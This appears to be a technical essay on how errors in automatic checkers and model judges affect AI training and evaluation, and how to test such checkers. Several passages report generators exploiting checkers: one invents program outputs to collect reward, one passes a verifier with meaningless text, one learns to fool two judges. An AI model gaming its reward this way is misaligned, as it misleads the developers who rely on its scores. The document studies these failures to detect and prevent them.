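A systematic error depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a particular word, so a generator can learn to produce or avoid that property. Suppose a visual judge misses narrow corridors whenever the drawing shows patterned flooring, and a fifth of the bad plans have patterned flooring. The false accept rate, f, starts at 0.20, as before. But bad plans with patterned floors get more reward than other bad plans, so the generator draws more of them. Once every plan has a patterned floor, f is 1. If 30 per cent of the plans are still good and the judge still fails a tenth of those, the reported pass rate has risen from 41 to 97 per cent without any improvement in the plans. The value of 1 − f − r has fallen from 0.7 to −0.1, so further training slightly favours bad plans.

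Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of checker errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained two small language models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Without the added errors, both models improved from about 20 per cent accuracy to about 90 per cent.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones at random, at rates of 20 or 50 per cent | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
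| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct one | Stalls below the level reached with the perfect checker |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below that level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

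The two words had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that goes with each word. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while one rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up the program's result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker.

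Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Common phrases caused a collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and a plateau if they tended to appear in correct ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers usually disappeared before they did any harm.

When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer within about 50 training steps. Almost all outputs then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. A floor plan generator trained with a tolerance of 0.05 m could likewise settle on corridors 0.85 m wide when the minimum is 0.90 m. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct one made the results worse, especially for one of the models, even though this checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start. The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor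 of the outcome.

Systematic false rejects did less damage because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. If a checker rejects every good output for some type of request, the generator cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that type.

### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

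*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well checkers for mathematical answers worked on a fixed set of outputs, then used some of the same checkers to train a generator. The errors it studied arose naturally rather than being planted. The set contained 8,000 answers by language models to questions from four collections. GPT-4o provided the reference labels by comparing each answer with the known correct answer. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.93).

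The researchers tested three rule-based validators on answers from the strongest of these models. About 99 per cent or more of the answers the validators passed were correct. But the validators rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected way, such as 45° instead of π/4. The simplest validator, which mainly compares strings of text, rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and the two that can interpret mathematical notation rejected 7 to 8 per cent. On general science questions, the three rejected between 42 and 65 per cent of correct answers. False rejections were more common for stronger models, which could solve questions with more complicated answers.

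A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so Huang and colleagues built combined checkers, in which a small model rechecks any answer the rules reject. The table compares three checkers on fixed answers from one collection and shows how well a generator did after training on that collection with each checker. The last column gives the generator's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 41.0 per cent before training.

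| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.5% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a general model | 3.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same model trained to verify answers | 2.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

The specially trained verifier rejected the fewest correct answers, but the generator learned to exploit it. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the same generator fell. The generator had begun to produce outputs that were not answers, such as a stray symbol or long meaningless text, and the verifier accepted them. The 55.6 per cent in the table comes from the best version saved during the run, so it does not show how far accuracy fell afterwards.

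The same verifier also failed on other data. On a second mathematics collection, the generator's best score was 55.5 per cent when trained with the verifier and 58.7 per cent when trained with rules alone. On science questions, it scored 36.4 per cent before training, 35.9 per cent after training with the verifier and 41.4 per cent after training with rules alone.

Testing on the fixed answers revealed little of this because ordinary models rarely answer a mathematics question with a stray symbol. The general model accepted many meaningless outputs when the researchers tested it on them, but the generator did not exploit this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger one might succeed with the same checker.

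A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning resisted exploitation much better. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This is only one verifier, and it also differed from the exploited one in size and training data, so skipping the written reasoning may not be what protected it.

GPT-4o is not a fully independent reference here, because its judgments helped train the verifier that failed. If the generator had found outputs that both models overrated, both scores would have risen. But the benchmark scores also fell, which supports GPT-4o's assessment.

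### No single tolerable error rate

Researchers disagree about how accurate a checker must be for training. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the apparent contradictions to differences in the kind of error and in training conditions, such as duration. For example, two studies that found checker errors fairly harmless had randomly reversed rewards, while one that found them destructive had put a model's own wrong answers into the answer key.

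Some models can learn well despite many random errors in the rewards. In an experiment that the survey covers, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. At 50 per cent there was no learning, as the theory predicts, since f and r are then both 0.5. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In a different training setup, random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

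Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two error rates separately while training a model to write code. These are some of the highest average test scores from their runs:

| | 5% false accepts | 30% false accepts | 50% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false rejects | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% false rejects | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% false rejects | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

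The score dropped substantially only when both rates were 50 per cent and the verdicts carried no information. The 0.781 in that case is a peak over many evaluations, so it is not evidence that the model learned. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between cells mean little. Plesner and colleagues say the results do not establish whether false accepts or false rejects are worse in general.

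A real checker's errors can be more harmful. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model as the checker, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter model. However, some systematic errors do little damage because the generator cannot exploit them. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on separate tests.

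A checker's error rates measured before training can also become outdated. Yefan Zhou and colleagues found that one type of model verifier caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 per cent from a strong one. They compared existing generators and did not train any against the verifier, so this is only indirect evidence about training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training.

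They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics. Some Qwen models can improve on popular benchmarks even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), random rewards raised one Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark questions. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the checker was any good.

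### A language model in place of a physics engine

"Vibe Building", the October 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, shows what can happen in search, where the generator does not change. Their system designs the concrete frame of a building in two alternating steps. A program first tests the thickest columns allowed. If the design passes, the program repeatedly halves the range of sizes to find the thinnest columns that still pass. If even the thickest columns fail, a language model chooses a larger change, such as adding a wall, and the column search starts again. A physics engine normally checks whether each design passes, using the margins described earlier.

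In one experiment, the researchers replaced the engine's verdict with a language model's and kept everything else the same. They ran each version three times on 60 buildings, then used the engine to check the designs each version had accepted. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Who decides whether a design passes | Accepted, out of 180 | Accepted and confirmed by the engine | False acceptances |
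|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 140 (77.8%) | 140 (77.8%) | 0% |
| The language model that also proposes changes | 89 (49.4%) | 37 (20.6%) | 58.4% |
| A stronger language model | 72 (40.0%) | 31 (17.2%) | 56.9% |

With the language model as judge, the system reported its results less accurately and designed worse buildings. When the judge wrongly accepts columns that are too thin, the program stops considering thicker ones and looks for even thinner ones. When the judge wrongly rejects a sound design, the system may try to repair it. With the first judge, the system used 44 per cent of its evaluations on misdirected repairs. The experiment does not show how many of the false acceptances came from the search and how many the judge would have made on any set of designs.

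A more important limitation of the comparison is that the judge saw the client's brief, the building code limits and the design's dimensions, but no output from the simulator. It would have had to estimate how far a tower sways in the wind, while the simulator calculated this through structural analysis. The experiment shows that a language model is a poor substitute for that analysis, but it did not test how well a judge would do if it received the calculated sway and only had to compare it with the limit.

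The engine was also guaranteed to record no false acceptances, because it checked its own decisions. The 77.8 per cent shows only that the system's claims matched the engine's rules, not that those rules are adequate.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends more on who gives the verdict on a design than on which language model proposes it. They compared their system with four general coding agents on 130 buildings, using four language models. Their system passed the engine's checks 77 to 91 per cent of the time, while one agent, Codex, ranged from 14 to 83 per cent. The agents could consult the same engine but decided for themselves when to stop. This fits the conclusion, but some agents also often ran out of time, which is unrelated to who gives the verdict. With one of the language models, Claude Code passed more often than the researchers' system (87 per cent against 77).

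### A building clause outside the physics check

The same study shows how a search can exploit an exact validator. Chinese building codes require a beam's clear span, the distance between its supporting columns, to be at least four times the beam's depth. The physics engine did not check this rule.

In the researchers' designs, thicker columns come with deeper beams and leave less space between the columns. If the columns stand 6 m apart and are 1.40 m thick, the standard beam is 1.12 m deep and spans 4.60 m, or 4.1 times its depth. If they are 1.45 m thick, the beam is 1.16 m deep and spans 4.55 m, or 3.9 times its depth, which breaks the clause. Thicker columns also make a building stiffer, which helps it pass the engine's checks. The system tried thicker columns before it tried adding a wall, so an ordinary search over column sizes, not aimed at finding loopholes, drifted towards designs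 that broke the clause.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, 356 of 390 designs passed the engine's checks, but only 181 of those met the beam clause. The researchers then made the program limit the beam depth and column thickness before each check, so every design checked met the clause.

| Share of all designs | Clause not enforced | Clause enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the physics engine | 91.3% | 61.5% |
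| Also meet the beam clause | 46.4% | 61.5% |
| Also pass a separate earthquake check | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Also pass a separate wind check | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Pass everything | 35.6% | 45.4% |

Each of the middle three rows counts designs that pass both the engine and one further check. Enforcing the clause cut the engine's pass rate by almost 30 percentage points, but the share of designs that passed every check rose by almost 10. Anyone looking only at the engine's pass rate would have concluded that the system had got worse. Among designs that passed the engine, the share that also passed all the other checks rose from 39 to 74 per cent.

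The coding agents had the same problem. On a separate set of 59 buildings, between 43 and 51 per cent of their otherwise acceptable designs broke the clause, compared with 72 per cent for the researchers' own system before they enforced the clause. Making the beams shallower could remove nearly all of that system's violations. But shallower beams are less stiff, so the corrected designs would have to go through the engine again.

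### Checks kept out of the loop

The earthquake and wind checks in the table are held out, so the system never receives their results while it is designing. During the search, the engine uses simplified calculations of how a building responds to an earthquake. The held-out earthquake check instead applies the recorded ground motion of a real earthquake, scaled to the building's site. The wind check uses three ten-minute series of wind speeds, some measured on a tall mast. Before the beam clause was enforced, a third of the designs that passed the engine failed the earthquake check and almost a quarter failed the wind check.

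A held-out check can reveal exploitation as it begins during training. Huang and colleagues noticed the problem because the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged. A developer who tracks both can stop training at that point or go back to an earlier version of the generator.

A held-out check cannot find an error that it shares with the main check. Jiang and colleagues' earthquake and wind checks use the same structural model of the building as the search, so they would miss any mistake in that model. Both also assume that the structure springs back to its original shape, and the earthquake check applies a single earthquake record in one direction. The researchers plan to test their designs with independent software. A design that passes every check in the table could still break one of the clauses that the checks leave out. These include a limit on the compression in columns, which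 is left out because the system does not provide the forces needed to calculate it.

Shared weaknesses are a particular concern when both checkers are language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a generator against one judge and assessed it with a separate, stronger one. The generator learned to fool both. It also won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark that uses a model judge.

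Held-out checks also lose some of their independence through repeated use. If developers compare fifty versions of a generator and keep the one with the best held-out score, they favour versions that benefit from that check's errors. They then need another check, or human inspection of new outputs, to estimate how good the chosen version is.

An accurate but resource-intensive checker can also be used during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with the perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases the generator still learned to trigger the faulty checker's error on nearly every output, but it combined the trigger with correct arithmetic.

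## How can a checker itself be tested?

A held-out check can reveal that a generator is exploiting a checker. Developers can find many of a checker's errors earlier, before they train or search with it, by giving it outputs whose correct verdict they already know or by comparing its verdicts with those of another checker or of people. The table shows six such tests applied to the floor plan checker.

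| Test | Example | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good outputs must pass | Twenty plans that architects have approved | False rejects | All false accepts, since a checker that passes everything would succeed |
| Planted defects must fail | The same plans with one corridor narrowed to 0.85 m | False accepts | False rejects, and defects that nobody thought to plant |
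| Harmless changes must not affect the verdict | A plan turned by 90 degrees, or given in millimetres instead of metres | Dependence on format, wording or order | Errors that affect both versions |
| Repeated runs must agree | The same file checked ten times | Randomness | Errors that recur every time |
| A separate checker must agree | A second program written from the same rules | Bugs in one of the two | Mistakes they share, such as a misread rule |
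| People must agree | Architects' verdicts on plans that passed, plans that failed and plans close to a limit | Both kinds of error, and gaps in the rules themselves | Rare errors, and errors that people also overlook |

Testers should first run the checker on known good outputs, because a planted defect is a useful test only if the checker accepts the same output without it. The good outputs should also vary. For example, SWE-bench's tests were sure to accept the original fix, so running them on that fix could not reveal that they would reject a correct patch with a different function name.

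Passing a few good plans is weak evidence that a checker rarely rejects good ones. A checker that wrongly fails 14 per cent of good plans still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ = 0.05). For 300 in a row, a checker with a false reject rate of 1 per cent has the same 5 per cent chance.

### Forty planted defects

Mutation testing plants defects in an output to see whether a checker catches them, and each altered output is called a mutant. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) uses this method on programs that check whether translated code still behaves like the original. The researchers start with a correct translation, plant one bug, such as a constant that is off by one, and run the checker again. The checker catches the mutant if it reports a wrong output or a crash.

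The procedure is the same for floor plans. Suppose a tester plants one defect in each of 40 copies of good plans, and the checker fails 34 of them. Its mutation score is 34/40, or 85 per cent. The tester then examines the six survivors, which are invented here for illustration:

| Change that the checker missed | Why the plan passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A corridor narrows from 1.20 m to 0.95 m | 0.95 m still meets the rule | Harmless |
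| A corridor narrows to 0.86 m | The program allows a tolerance of 0.05 m, although the file gives exact widths | Gap |
| A wall juts into a corridor and leaves 0.70 m | The program measures the width only at the two ends | Gap |
| A bedroom loses its door | The bedroom has a second door | Harmless |
| A bedroom's only door moves to the middle of the floor | The program counts doors but ignores where they are | Gap |
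| A bathroom moves entirely inside a bedroom | The program looks for walls that cross, and none do | Gap |

Two changes were harmless because the plans still met all three of the client's constraints. Leaving them out gives a score of 34/38, or 89 per cent. The other four survivors expose gaps that the developer can fix, which is more useful than the score. The tester has to judge whether a survivor is harmless by comparing its plan with the client's constraints, because every survivor would seem harmless if judged by the program's own rules.

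The 34 caught plans also need a quick look. If deleting a door damaged the file, the checker may have failed the plan only because it could not read the file. For a similar reason, the C-to-Rust study does not count a program as caught if it hangs or differs only in its error messages. The reported share of catches is an upper limit for one translation system, because its records did not separate such cases from real catches, and a lower limit for three others, because some mutants hung.

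The checker missed 11 per cent of the real defects, but this figure depends on which defects the tester planted, so it is not the checker's false accept rate for generated plans. If the tester had narrowed every corridor to 0.30 m, the test would not have revealed the excessive tolerance, and the score would have been higher. Mutation tests also cannot measure false rejects, and neither can the feature removal in WorldBench.

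After fixing the four gaps, the developer needs to test the checker on new defects, because it has been adjusted to catch the old ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a program that verifies AI agents' answers to scientific computing tasks. After the researchers calibrated the program, it made no mistakes on their main set of planted errors and harmless changes. They then froze it and ran it on 1,200 audit cases, and its verdict differed from the intended one on 9. That count predates human review of the disputed cases, so some of the intended verdicts may be wrong.

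### Planted defects in animated scenes

When a checker returns a score instead of a verdict, the tester can measure how far each planted defect lowers it. Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *VibePrevisBench*, did this for a benchmark in which AI agents write code for animated 3D scenes. Each scene produces a rough video that a video generator can later make realistic. A validator compares the scene with hidden facts, such as where people stand, when they move and where the camera points. It then averages up to nine partial scores. The researchers planted defects in 12 high-scoring scenes:

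| Planted defect | Points lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The camera turns by 90 degrees, in both the camera records and the pictures | 21.0 |
| Only one person remains | 12.1 |
| All action starts 4 seconds late | 9.8 |
| The camera turns by 90 degrees, in the camera records only | 3.6 |
| The people float 1 m higher | 0.8 |

The two camera results show that the tester has to apply a defect to everything the checker reads. The validator checks both the recorded camera angles and what each shot shows. When the researchers changed only the records, the validator still detected no fault in the shots, so the score barely fell.

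The validator's physical validity check misses floating people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the entire loss came from this check, its partial score fell by only about 7 points out of 100 (0.8 × 9). Averaging makes the problem worse, since a scene that scored zero for physical validity would lose only about 11 points overall.

### Why planted defects may not resemble real ones

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the claim that tests able to detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes this claim as well supported by studies of real software. However, the earlier comparisons described in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) had conflicting results. One found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of whether tests will detect real faults, while another, about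 the order in which to run tests, concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults.

One reason to doubt tests that use planted defects is that simple defects are the easiest to plant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard methods of planting them may produce too many small arithmetic and logical bugs and too few faulty algorithms. Testers still use these methods because real faults are hard to collect. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), an earlier team could reproduce only 52 per cent of the deep-learning software faults in existing collections.

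Real defects may also appear only on inputs that a checker doesn't run. The C-to-Rust study found 160 defects in translations that various systems had released, and 121 of them appeared only on inputs that the system's own check had never run. A bug planted in a line that every test runs would be much easier to catch than these.

A checker that only tests for consistency can miss an error that is repeated across outputs. An agent might copy a wrong price into a spreadsheet and then into an invoice, and a checker that only compares the two documents would pass them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 135 checkers for long tasks across several applications. Of these, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so they could accept outputs that agreed with each other but were wrong. The researchers therefore tied each checker to known correct values before using it.

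Developers can make planted defects more realistic by copying errors that people have found in the generator's outputs. For the flat, that might mean a bathroom reachable only through someone's bedroom. A tester working through the three written constraints would never plant that defect.

### Changes that should and should not matter

A validator should give the same verdict if the rooms in a file appear in a different order. The scientific computing program had to accept harmless changes of this kind while rejecting real errors. It rejected all 9,901 answers that ignored one dimension of the input. The researchers also altered the numbers in 2,315 answers by various amounts. Such tests show how large an error must be before the checker rejects it, and the developer can compare that threshold with the intended tolerance.

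A judge can be tested with harmless changes, such as rewording the question or swapping the order of two options. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that reliability depends on the criterion. On one set of responses, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. More detailed instructions tended to make judges' scores more consistent across wordings.

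A judge that ignored the question would pass all these tests, so it should also be tested with changes that ought to reverse its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and used a language model to reverse the meaning of the criterion, leaving the conversation and the response unchanged. A response that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, but the judge changed its verdict for only 16.8 per cent of Gemma's responses and 32.2 per cent of Llama's. The reversed criteria were checked by hand. Some may still have been faulty, but such errors are unlikely to explain rates this low.

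### Repeated runs

In VibePrevisBench, the validator scored 2,786 scenes more than once during development and gave each scene the same score every time. This shows that the validator is repeatable, but not that it is correct, because a scene with floating people would get the same overly generous score on every run.

Judges are less repeatable than programmatic validators. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 480 generated images whose prompts require knowledge of the world, such as what a torii gate at a Japanese shrine looks like. The judge answered a checklist about each image, and an image passed only if it met every required item. The researchers compared the answers with human labels, then reran the judge with the same settings and tried two other models.

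| | First run | Second run | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions: agreement with people | 94.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Single questions: Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Single questions: errors in the image that the judge missed | 19.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| Whole images: Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Running the same judge again reduced agreement with people about as much as switching to a different model did. At least 2.8 per cent of the answers must have changed between the two runs. The true share is probably higher, because changes that raise agreement partly offset changes that lower it.

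KnowVis does not establish the cause. The judge's answers may vary at random, or the supplier may have changed the preview model. Selection is another possible cause, because the researchers had used half of the 480 images to refine the judge's instructions. If they kept the wording that did best in a particular run, part of its success was luck that a second run would not repeat. Reusing those images also means that neither kappa is a clean measure of how the judge does on new ones.

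The researchers also used the judge to rank ten image generators on the 240 prompts they had not used to refine the instructions. The rankings changed less between runs than the individual answers did. The same two generators came top in both runs, and none of the ten moved by more than two places. A developer who only wants to rank generators could tolerate this much variation, but someone who uses the judge to accept or reject single images should run it several times and report the spread.

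### A second checker

VibePrevisBench also uses Gemini 4 to judge whether a viewer of each video could recognise the people, places and actions. Chen and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. The three judges ranked the 11 agents almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.96, but the correlations for single videos were only 0.73 to 0.79.

The judges' average scores also differed: Gemini 4 gave 75.3 points, while the other two gave 61.1 and 61.0. With a pass mark of 70, a developer would accept many more videos using Gemini 4 than using either of the others, even though all three rank the agents in largely the same order. Rank correlations cannot show this difference, so testing a checker for hard constraints requires comparing the verdicts themselves.

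Agreement would not prove the judges right either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models that evaluate each other can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment. Two validators can likewise agree because their programmers misread a rule in the same way.

### Choosing outputs for people to label

A random sample of outputs is often a poor way to test a checker. If the checker passes 95 per cent of plans, a random sample of 100 will include only about five that it failed, which is too few to tell how often it rejects good plans. Developers can instead sample passed and failed plans separately, then weight each labelled plan by the number of plans it represents. If they label 20 plans from a group of 2,000, for example, each counts as 100.

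Yang and colleagues sampled this way to test DepthBenchCAD's validator for machine parts. They grouped the records by the model that wrote the program, the kind of change to the dimensions, and the validator's verdict, then took up to 20 records from each group, for a total of 800. Two experts labelled every record without knowing the model or the verdict. Their kappa was 0.80 before they discussed and settled their disagreements.

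| Model that wrote the programs | Failure rate according to experts | Failure rate according to the validator | Failures that the validator missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.1% | 9.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6% | 31.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.6% | 38.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3% | 44.6% | 7.6% |

The validator ranked the models correctly and almost never rejected a good result. But it missed a larger share of failures for models that failed more often, which reduced the measured gap between the best and worst models from 39 points to 35. If the researchers had tested it only on GPT-5.5's programs, they would have found no errors.

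The sample should specifically include borderline cases, because a small measurement error can change their verdict. Yang and colleagues exclude results awaiting human review from any analysis that needs a pass or fail. Accuracy calculated without such cases applies only to the clearer ones.

### When the annotator sees the score

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a validator that scores how language models use software tools. The validator compares a model's tool calls with a reference list and gives four scores, including one for choosing the right tools and one for supplying the right parameters. The researchers chose 120 difficult tasks, 84 of which had at least one imperfect score. An annotator checked each of the 480 scores and agreed with 445 (92.7 per cent).

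Of the 35 disagreements, 21 concerned parameters. In about 16 of these, the model had supplied an extra parameter that the tool accepts but the reference call did not include. The validator gave these calls half credit, while the annotator considered them correct. Planted defects would not have exposed this problem, because the validator was penalising good outputs. The problem is probably rare, since only 0.83 per cent of the 186,654 tool calls in the full benchmark had extra parameters and no other parameter fault.

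The 92.7 per cent figure may be too high, because the annotators saw the validator's score before deciding and may have accepted a plausible score without working out the answer themselves. Each task also had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. Yang and colleagues' design provides stronger evidence because it used two experts who could not see the verdict.

The ranking of six model judges on the same 120 tasks also depended on the reference. QwQ-32B came first when Verma and colleagues measured agreement with the validator, but their scores place it third when the annotators' corrections replace the 35 disputed verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to second. These figures should be treated with some caution, because correcting 35 of 480 verdicts should change a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, yet one judge's average fell by 10.2.

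Some human studies test only part of a checking system. For VibePrevisBench, an annotator watched one pair of videos for each of the 242 tasks and picked the video that was easier to understand. The agents' win rates had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with the judges' average scores, which supports the judges' ranking of the agents. The study did not test the judges' individual verdicts. It also did not test the validator, because nobody was asked whether the videos matched the brief.

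### People make mistakes too

If people are fallible, a disagreement does not prove that the checker is wrong. Suppose the human labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time. A perfect checker would then agree with them on only 95 per cent of outputs. A checker that is itself wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the people, would agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent.

A second person with the same error rate would also agree with the first 90.5 per cent of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a useful benchmark for a checker. A checker that reaches it may be about as accurate as one person, and demanding 99 per cent agreement would be unreasonable.

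More annotators make the reference more accurate. If three people each err 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong on 0.7 per cent of outputs. This assumes their errors are independent, which they aren't if all three misunderstand the same instruction.

For KnowVis, five people independently answered 288 of the checklist questions. They were unanimous on 83 per cent and split three to two on 7 per cent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The judge's kappa of 0.82 in its first run is higher, but it is a different statistic computed on a larger set of images, so it does not show that the judge is more accurate than people.

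Researchers often ask someone to re-examine the cases where the checker and the human labelers disagree. This can correct wrong labels, but it can only raise the checker's measured accuracy, because no one reviews the errors that the checker and the labelers share. Re-examining some of the cases where they agree would reduce this bias.

People may also change their criteria while they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues built a tool that helps developers create checkers for language models' outputs. The developer grades some outputs, and the tool selects the code or judge instructions whose results best match those grades. The researchers found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift.

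For instance, an architect might approve 14 plans by corridor width, then reach one with a pillar in the middle of the corridor. The architect would then realise the rule should measure the clear space beside obstacles, and that some of the first 14 verdicts may be wrong. Those errors would come from a gap between the written rule and the client's requirement, which the new plan exposed, and not from carelessness.

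Shankar and colleagues note that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people see, so people can't write them all down beforehand. A practical response is to label a first batch of outputs to improve the rules, stop changing the rules, and then label a new batch to test the checker. Otherwise, the same labels would both shape the checker and measure its accuracy.

Criteria can also change over longer periods. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected ratings of research ideas in two waves and used unchanged control ideas to separate changes in the raters' standards from changes in the ideas' quality. Architects could similarly receive a few old plans in each new batch.

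### When to test again

A developer should repeat the tests after changing the checker's code, settings or software libraries, changing the specification, replacing a judge, or rewording a judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge version changed scores by different amounts and in different directions for proposals and code reviews, so developers have to test a new version on their own kind of output. Switching to a model from another family was at least as disruptive as changing versions. Even if a developer uses a fixed version name, the supplier may alter the model behind it.

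If average scores suddenly fall, either the outputs have become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduced the second case by using the same judge model with an instruction to choose the lower score in borderline cases. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can regularly rescore a fixed set of old outputs. Because those outputs don't change, any shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the judge.

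However, a fixed set of labeled outputs cannot show whether a checker has become less accurate as generators change. GenEval's detector would give the same verdicts on images from 2023 today as it did then, no matter how badly it judged images from newer generators. People therefore also have to label new outputs whenever the generator changes, including after it is trained against the checker.

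## What can be concluded from the scores of an imperfect checker?

Once developers have measured a checker's false accept rate f and false reject rate r, they can correct its reported pass rate A. Solving the earlier relation A = f + (1 − f − r)H for the true share of good outputs gives

H = (A − f) / (1 − f − r).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

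Suppose a floor plan checker passes 10 per cent of bad plans, fails 5 per cent of good ones, and passes 600 of 1,000 new plans. The estimated share of good plans is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 58.8 per cent. The correction is small because about 41 bad plans pass and 29 good ones fail, so the errors nearly cancel out. If the checker had passed only 15 per cent of the plans, the estimate would be 5.9 per cent, and more than half of the plans it passed would be bad. A pass rate below 10 per cent would give a negative estimate. This can happen by chance, or because the checker passes a smaller share of bad plans in this set than in the set used to measure its error rates.

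The same relation can set a pass mark for a whole batch, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for failure rates. If a client requires at least 90 per cent of the plans to be good, the pass mark is for this checker to pass at least 86.5 per cent of them (0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90), plus a margin for uncertainty.

### How certain is the corrected figure?

The corrected figure has three sources of sampling error, because the developer has seen only some of the generator's outputs and has estimated both f and r from limited numbers of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them in one formula. With n automatic verdicts, and human labels on m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

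[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − H)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + H² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − f − r)².

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. For the checker above, the formula gives these margins:

| Automatic verdicts | Labelled plans used to measure f and r | Margin around 58.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Error rates known exactly | ±3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 100 bad and 100 good | ±5.4 points |
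| 100,000 | 100 bad and 100 good | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20 bad and 20 good | ±9.9 points |

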